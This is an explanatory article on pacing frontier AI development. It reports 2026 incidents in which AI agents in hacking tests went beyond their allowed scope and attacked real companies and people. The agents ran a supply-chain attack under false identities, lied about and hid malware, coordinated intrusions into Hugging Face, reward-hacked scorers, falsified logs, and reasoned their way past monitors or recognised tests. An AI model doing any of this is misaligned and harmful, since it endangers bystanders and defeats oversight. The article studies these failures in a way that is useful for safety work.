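# Should frontier AI be developed only as fast as it can be done responsibly? Tail risk, labour disruption and the case for a slower pace

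## What does it mean to develop frontier AI only as fast as it can be done responsibly?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do most of that work. In 2026, many people at those companies and some lawmakers argued, in various forms, that developers should advance these systems no faster than they can make them safe.

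The claim rests mainly on the possibility of a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Nobody knows how likely that is. It is a tail risk, an extremely bad outcome whose probability is low or unknown. People who want a slower pace often also mention the more familiar worry of labour disruption (lost jobs, lower wages and blocked careers as AI takes over paid work).

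Developers train an AI model by running a very large program over enormous amounts of data and adjusting the program's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, gives the model its basic abilities, and later stages shape how it behaves. Deployment means putting the trained model to use. Companies may release a model to the public, but they also deploy models internally to write code and run experiments for the next generation.

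An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a task of many steps with little supervision. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects this to lead to "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and would have every interface that a person working remotely has, including internet access.

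Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules, so when a model misbehaves there is no faulty line of code to find and correct. This problem becomes more pressing as models take over AI research. Amodei estimates in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. People in the field use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems speeding up the research that produces more capable AI systems.

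### Four things people call slowing AI

Suppose a company finishes a new model in January. It could pause, selling the January model but not training a successor until the summer. It could keep training but forbid its researchers to use the January model in their work for three months, which would limit the rate of capability gains without stopping them. It could keep the model from the public for half a year while using it to write code for its successor, which would delay release but leave the frontier moving as fast as before. Or it could release the model at once and find that hospitals and banks take ten years to fit it into their work. Diffusion, the spread of existing AI through firms and jobs, would then be slow even though the developer had not slowed down.

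Real proposals also treat development and diffusion separately. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised a call for labs to pause training models beyond a certain level. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market, so diffusion could have continued at full speed.

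Holding back releases is nearly the reverse case. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats it as a separate scenario and does not count it as pacing, because capabilities keep growing in the meantime. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI already often keep their most capable models in-house for months.

The word "pause" is also a poor guide to how much a measure slows things down. Anthropic took two steps in November 2026 that make the point. It put off the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. It also adopted, as an experiment, what La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes as a 14-day waiting period, during which the company may not use a newly trained model for research into the next one's capabilities. Six weeks sounds like the larger sacrifice. Eli Lifland (2026), in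 *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the opposite. His group, the AI Futures Project, builds forecasting models of AI development, and its median figures are these:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the take-off | about 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
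| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027, applied to every model improvement | about 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

The exact numbers deserve little weight. They come from one group's model, and Lifland calls the uncertainty high and thinks the first row is slightly too low. He favours a full pause, though, so he has no stake in making small measures look good. The ordering is easier to believe. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the pretraining delay. A waiting period, by contrast, acts directly on the loop in which one model helps to build the next.

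Pacing is the usual name for limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. It may or may not include a pause.

### A rule that sets no speed

"Only as fast as is responsible" is a conditional rule that doesn't specify a speed. A person who accepts it may change nothing, if they think present safeguards are good enough, or conclude that the work must stop, if they think nobody knows how to control a machine much cleverer than people. The institute behind the 2023 letter has backed quite different speeds. That letter called for a six-month pause. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition with no end date, to stay in place until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably and strong public support.

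The rule determines a speed only if someone decides how much risk is acceptable, who judges whether a developer meets that standard, and what happens when a developer does not.

People tend to leave the standard for "responsibly" vague. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote cites as precedent an OECD principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much easier test to pass. A one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster might be a reasonable risk for a large enough benefit, but it would still leave reasonable doubt about safety.

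The most developed recent version comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He wants a law under which government could block a model that poses an "unacceptable risk" during training, during internal use or at release. Models past certain capability thresholds would have to wait until safety and security had improved to match. But he gives no values for the thresholds, as Diario TI noted in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and leaves them to a qualified agency. Lifland agrees that government should have this power, but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls given the current state of the science of risk assessment.

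For now the companies mostly fill all three roles themselves. Anthropic decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security, judged that it fell short, and delayed. It says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei insisted that no safety incident lay behind the decision. Anthropic did apply the rule to itself and gave something up, but it also chose its own penalty, which set its progress back by a few days if Lifland is roughly right.

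The argument about standards depends on a factual dispute about how far developers can reduce the risks. Amodei believes that with the right choices they can make the risks "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that even the best practice Anthropic offers as a model for others is "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, almost any frontier development would be too fast to count as responsible.

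Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls halting all further progress "red-lighting" and approving the next step once it is safe enough "green-lighting" (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). A conditional rule needs both, while a plain moratorium needs only red-lighting. Carlsmith expects green-lighting to be harder to set up between countries, since shared institutions for approving a model might need to see algorithms that its owners want to keep secret.

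### From a six-month pause to pacing

The 2023 letter appeared on 22 March and eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Its signatories called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. They asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, whether we should "automate away all the jobs", and whether we should risk losing control of civilisation. They also stated the conditional rule that development should go ahead "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

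The request itself, though, was for a pause of fixed length, starting immediately, regardless of any test results. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, points out that it ties a pause to tests for dangerous capabilities, unlike earlier calls for a moratorium. It also cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreement may have been this high because the question did not define "sufficiently".

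By July 2026 the request had changed again. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A week later employees of the leading developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a "real risk" that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing the whole frontier do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

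This request is narrower than headlines about a slowdown suggest. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare for later coordination and were not calling for a change of pace now. He thinks this is partly why so many could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger of extinction is very high, complained for much the same reason that the statement is too mild. The statement does not mention jobs.

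It also does not represent the whole industry. According to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses staff totals from LinkedIn, the early signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Its weight comes from the seniority of its signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. As Fortune (2026) observed, they come from companies that normally compete fiercely.

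Others moved in the same direction that summer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden. In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to coordinate on pacing. In their letter, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they warned of a rush to build highly capable systems before solving alignment and safety.

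On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave the definition that much of the later debate uses. He wrote that pacing means companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and third-party evaluators confirm that they have. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His three-step plan starts with outside evaluators and ends with global coordination.

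He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had, he said, been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, driven mainly by its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, from which he concluded that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, but did not give it as a reason for changing his mind.

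He also said that a slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks time spent studying current models would be worthwhile. In November he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

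### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the case for a slower pace runs as follows. The sections after this one test its premises.

1. Faster development raises the chance of catastrophe.
2. That chance is large enough to outweigh the cost of delay.
3. Developers and governments can turn extra time into safety.
4. Job loss calls mainly for remedies other than slower frontier development.
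5. Developers and countries can slow down without handing the lead to less careful actors.

If all five hold, developers should advance frontier AI no faster than they can make it safe, and tail risk is the main reason.

Premises 1 and 3 both start from the idea that safety work takes time, as Carlsmith says. If each generation of AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe, people are relying on luck. But one premise could be true without the other. Speed might add to the danger even if delay would do nothing to reduce it, because researchers had no good use for the time. It also matters how much time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years.

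The second premise implies that slowing down does harm, and Amodei acknowledges this. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI can speed up medicine, slowing it down will leave other families in that position, and the slowdown would not be justified if the chance of catastrophe were small enough.

Unlike the other premises, premise 4 supports only the claim that tail risk is the main reason to slow down. If it were false, and slower frontier development were the best protection for workers, that claim would fail, but the case for slowing down would get stronger. The 2023 signatories seem to have accepted both views of how to protect workers. They listed lost jobs among their reasons for alarm, but they also asked for well-resourced institutions to cope with the economic disruption, and a government could set those up at any speed of development.

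Many sympathetic people hesitate at premise 5. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be restraining AI quite a lot, but he worries that actual attempts at restraint could concentrate power or cede ground to authoritarian governments. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, signed the July statement but commented that it "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad implementation can make things worse.

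## What did AI agents do without authorisation in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and one government institute found that AI agents they were testing had attacked real companies and people without being told to. These attacks were unsanctioned actions, meaning things an agent does outside the scope its operators set or intended. They are the main recent evidence that present safeguards fall short. Most of them happened in cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can break into computers, so it matters a lot how each test was set up.

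### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. One of its tools is the cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. In late July AISI was comparing a new range with an older one, using 122 runs across seven models.

AISI had deliberately let the agents use the open internet, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most that the models could do. Both choices are common practice in tests of frontier models. The public cannot get the models with the classifiers switched off.

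On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour and then reviewed all 122. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found none in the 44 runs of the other five models.

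Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That isn't a good estimate of how often it would do so in general, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had set up. Later agents found these and used them.

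The long effort was also the most serious case. According to extracts from AISI's technical report that the programmer Willison (2026) published in *Incident Report*, the agent searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for words connected with its task. It found an open-source project, meaning one whose code anyone can read and offer changes to, and mistook it for part of the test. It then settled on a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target is likely to install.

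The agent opened a GitHub account and offered the project a malicious code change, described as a fix for a crash. It looked up the project's maintainers, emailed them under invented names and sent them files. It also left instructions aimed at other people's AI coding assistants, in case one of them would run the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment meant for testing such code, and the agent briefly had access to that environment.

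Someone then warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It used a second false account to post a supposedly independent review that found nothing wrong, then thanked the reviewer. The maintainer rejected the change.

AISI found no real-world harm from any of this, although the agent had tried to deceive several people who had no part in the test. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, and it helped AISI remove what they had left behind. AISI thought harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, where the attack failed only because the people it targeted were alert.

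AISI gave four explanations:

- The agent pursued its goal persistently and kept trying new routes, some of which involved deceiving people. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone.
- The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope.
- The internet was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.
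- Nobody had told the agent to keep off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. AISI had not thought that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

OpenAI's account doesn't quite match the last of these. Country News reported that OpenAI said both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions involved using the internet in ways the prompt forbade. Perhaps the prompts differed between runs.

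AISI had given the agents internet access, so they reached real targets without escaping a sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which an agent is supposed to work. None of them tried to break into AISI's own systems. Willison therefore found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, took a similar view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. She worried that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident.

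They have a point, and AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. But the faulty prompts can't fully explain it, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The task was to break into a simulated network, which didn't call for false identities or an attack on a stranger's software.

### Did the agent think its victims were real?

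When AISI first disclosed the incident, it could not say whether the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas". If it believed everyone it met was a character in the exercise, the incident looks more like a misunderstanding, and clearer information might have prevented it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's follow-up study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), tested this. A model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it periodically writes a summary of what it has done and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected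 with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it direct questions about the maintainer. A simulator with no internet access produced all the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the outside world.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it carried on anyway. With all 16, it continued in all 25 trials (the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing). When they also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

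The facts about who would be hurt made no visible difference to what the model did, while a direct order mostly worked. This is somewhat reassuring for people designing tests, but less so for those who hoped alignment training would make such orders unnecessary.

The reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. It took the project's settings file for Anthropic's coding assistant as a sign that the test's designers had planted the project as bait, though many real programmers have such a file. In some answers it treated dates in 2026 as evidence that its surroundings were artificial, although the year was 2026. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue with its plan.

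Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training and describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect.

If they are right, the problem is harder to catch than an honest mistake. Developers monitor agents partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Mythos 5 was also involved in one of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic found that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

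Other models showed a similar gap between words and actions. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models showed a clear gap. A model's chain of thought may also not reflect what drives its behaviour. In November AISI was still sharing its transcripts with METR, which evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, for an independent review.

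### The attack on Hugging Face

About two weeks before the AISI incident, OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation on a much larger scale. In that case, OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a given weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, both running with reduced safeguards. The research model did most of the damage. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, but the agents found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service from which they could fetch software.

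METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They assigned each other jobs, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to learn something useful to the rest.

Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit didn't give them a way in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198.

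Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags without solving anything. But they had also read the published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

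METR found that some agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task, so confusion about what was real explains this case less well. One agent wrote that using a leaked password against an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", but continued. Another stopped on the grounds that it should not harm real infrastructure. A different agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

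Hugging Face suffered real harm. OpenAI said in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took full control of at least one, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also downloaded four private code repositories. On the way they broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and afterwards they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said that its customers' data was not affected.

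Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's account of the break-in, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, as Fortune (2026) reported.

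OpenAI's timeline is also a partial answer to Mitchell, because the behaviour began before the hacking test, in quite ordinary work where nobody had asked the agents to hack anything. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files online. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, and it tried to compromise the shared software service to get the files. Four days later an agent that needed a protein database left a note on the same service, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it.

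By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal OpenAI team saw signs of both the message board and the forbidden access. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board.

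OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face ended, and linked it to the attack the next day. It now says some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to several causes, including their persistence on tasks that seemed impossible and their tendency to pick up goals from one another. The cause most relevant to the pace of development is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model, it found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI had therefore unintentionally, and partly, trained the model to do what it later did to Hugging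 Face.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, gathered the evidence over six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

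### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers disclosed intrusions by their agents over the following weeks. Anthropic reported three, involving different Claude models in hacking contests run by outside parties. According to *AI Safety* (2026), the agents had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected, so the systems they attacked were real. The instructions also set no limits on where the agents could search. These intrusions were therefore more excusable than the others, at least at the start.

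Harm from a test can spread to people who have nothing to do with it. In one simulated supply-chain exercise, an agent published a malicious package to the Python Package Index, a public library from which programmers install code. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) points out that such a package can reach automated scanners and anyone who installs it, so sealing off the machine the agent runs on is not enough. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and later added filters that block suspicious actions as they happen.

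Less is on record about Meta and Google. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an August notice from Meta about an outside contractor's cyber test of its model Muse Spark 1.1. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In September, NBC News reported that Google said one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. OpenAI also disclosed another incident, which it attributed to a misconfiguration by Irregular, a company that runs cyber tests for developers.

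These cases are hard to turn into a rate, since they are only the ones that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. METR has kept a broader list, which had 44 entries by the time it called for independent investigations of such events, The Decoder reported. The list covers agents that went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. AISI started auditing its past tests for behaviour it might have missed.

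### Testing for the same behaviour in simulation

After its own incident, AISI built a test to find out how common such attacks are. The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios, each a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be available by accident. Another model simulated the outside world, so the agents could not reach or harm anyone. As before, AISI switched off the developers' filters, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

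The measure is how often a model went all the way and tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, reported results for OpenAI's models in September, and Järviniemi and colleagues published a wider comparison in November:

| Model | Developer | September | November |
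| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | not reported | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 29% | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | not reported | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 6% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | not reported | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | not reported | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | 0% |

The researchers asked for scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour, so the percentages do not estimate how often the models would attack someone in normal use. The comparisons between models are more informative than the percentages.

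Even the zeros need careful interpretation, because models didn't complete attacks for different reasons. For GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, the main reason in their chains of thought was that they had run into practical obstacles or expected to. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra mostly held back because the attack was harmful or out of scope. A model that stops because it can't get past a sign-up page may well continue once it is more capable, and OpenAI's three models attacked more often with each new release.

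In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. Each time it got the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written the message. When the researchers added one sentence clarifying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

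The biggest reason to doubt GPT-6 Astra's figures is that it usually recognised the simulation. In the November study, it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave better when the consequences appear real. Souly and colleagues still find the behaviour concerning, partly because the model sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Some of the evidence it gave for fabrication was also wrong. In one case, it called a string of characters fake for being one character too short, but the length was correct.

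For Anthropic's newer models, the test is more likely to understate how often they would attack than to overstate it. Mythos 5.1 attempted the full attack in only one of its 300 runs, far fewer than Mythos 5. But the newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, a suspicion Mythos 5 raised in just 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether Anthropic fixed the problem or its models got better at recognising the test.

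## What do these incidents show about the risk of catastrophe?

Nobody was hurt in the 2026 incidents, and none of them came near a catastrophe. People who treat them as a warning are inferring something about very large harms from small ones. The inference has five steps:

1. The behaviour was real, not an artefact of the way people set up or interpreted the tests.
2. More capable models will still behave this way.
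3. Models will become capable enough to do far more damage.
4. The safeguards around them will fail when it matters.
5. The damage will be too great or too lasting for people to recover from.

The evidence is weaker for later items on the list. Agents did attack real companies and people. According to Scientific American, AISI called the Mythos 5 case its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. For the last item, there is no direct evidence that the damage would be irreversible, because no incident has caused harm on anything like that scale.

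### How often agents went out of bounds

The nearest thing to a rate is AISI's count of 10 out of 122 runs, or 8.2%. With so few runs, chance could have shifted this figure considerably, and the 95% Wilson interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The formula assumes that the runs were independent, but later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. Linked runs carry less information than independent ones, so the true range is wider, by an amount that can't be calculated from the count alone. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, for example, the range would be about 3% to 21%.

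The 8.2% is also an average over models that behaved very differently. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, with a range of about 11% to 35% on the same assumption. The five models that never went out of bounds had only 44 runs between them, and a true rate as high as 8% could still produce no cases in 44 runs. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less, the overall figure would probably have been higher.

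Neither figure measures how often this happens in ordinary use. The models were asked to hack with the filters switched off, which is unlike being asked to summarise a contract, and AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But people give AI models an enormous number of tasks. A behaviour that occurs once in a million tasks would almost certainly not appear in 122 runs, yet it would happen about once a day if people set a million tasks a day.

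### Do more capable models still do it?

In AISI's later simulations, OpenAI's models behaved worse with each release, while Anthropic's newest models almost never attacked. If the Anthropic results are right, a developer can train the behaviour out of its models within months, so we can't infer from these incidents that catastrophe will follow.

But models are getting better at recognising tests. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, reports that about half the time, GPT-6 Astra recognised that it was being tested. When the testers told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

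To take an example with invented numbers, suppose you think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model always passes your tests, and an unsafe one fails them nine times out of ten. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 50% to about 9%.

Now suppose an unsafe model recognises the tests half the time, and behaves well whenever it does. The tests will catch it only 45% of the time, so a pass still leaves a 35% chance that it is unsafe. If it always recognised the tests, a pass would be no evidence that it is safe.

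A bad test result is harder to discount than a good one. A model that attacks someone during a test has shown that it will attack under some conditions, although it might hold back if it thought the victim was real. Such a model would still be dangerous whenever it mistook a real person for a simulated one, and Mythos 5 argued itself into that mistake about a real programmer.

### How fast are capabilities growing?

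The best recent evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. They tracked an index that combines each model's scores on many benchmarks, and they included models that Anthropic had not released.

METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into training a model, was not the cause. Its guess was that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

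Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, list two reasons METR gave to be careful with these numbers. The speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and the index may understate Anthropic's earlier progress. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion. Staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with the company progressing about twice as fast, unless they overestimated or something other than their own work was holding the company back.

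Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. In September it had found no sustained doubling of its research speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) reports that it then estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In a reply to METR, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*,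 2026).

The writer Ramez Naam thinks people read too much into benchmarks. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At OpenAI, models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and at Google the figure was about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmark trends were 33 times too high for OpenAI, even after Naam adjusted its figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks.

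A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would close in under two years if task length doubled every four months. Naam replies that real-world task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than that between June and October. In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He also says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

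Naam's figures are good evidence against an imminent runaway in AI research, where unreliable work wastes researchers' time. They are less reassuring about attacks, because an attacker who fails many times needs only one success. If 700 agents each had a 1% chance of finding a way into a company, and their attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly get in. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a company whose models, on Naam's reading, were reliable for only a few minutes of work at a time.

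The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the recent acceleration, and that each unit of progress now costs more. The only input METR ruled out was faster growth in training compute, so both could be partly right. In either case, the incidents are a reason for concern if capabilities keep growing, even if that growth is not explosive.

### Would the safeguards hold?

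Amodei reads the Hugging Face attack as a warning about misalignment. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees it as a badly run test in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He points out that a human at OpenAI launched the agents, and that the attack wouldn't have happened with a physical firewall or with the ordinary filters switched on.

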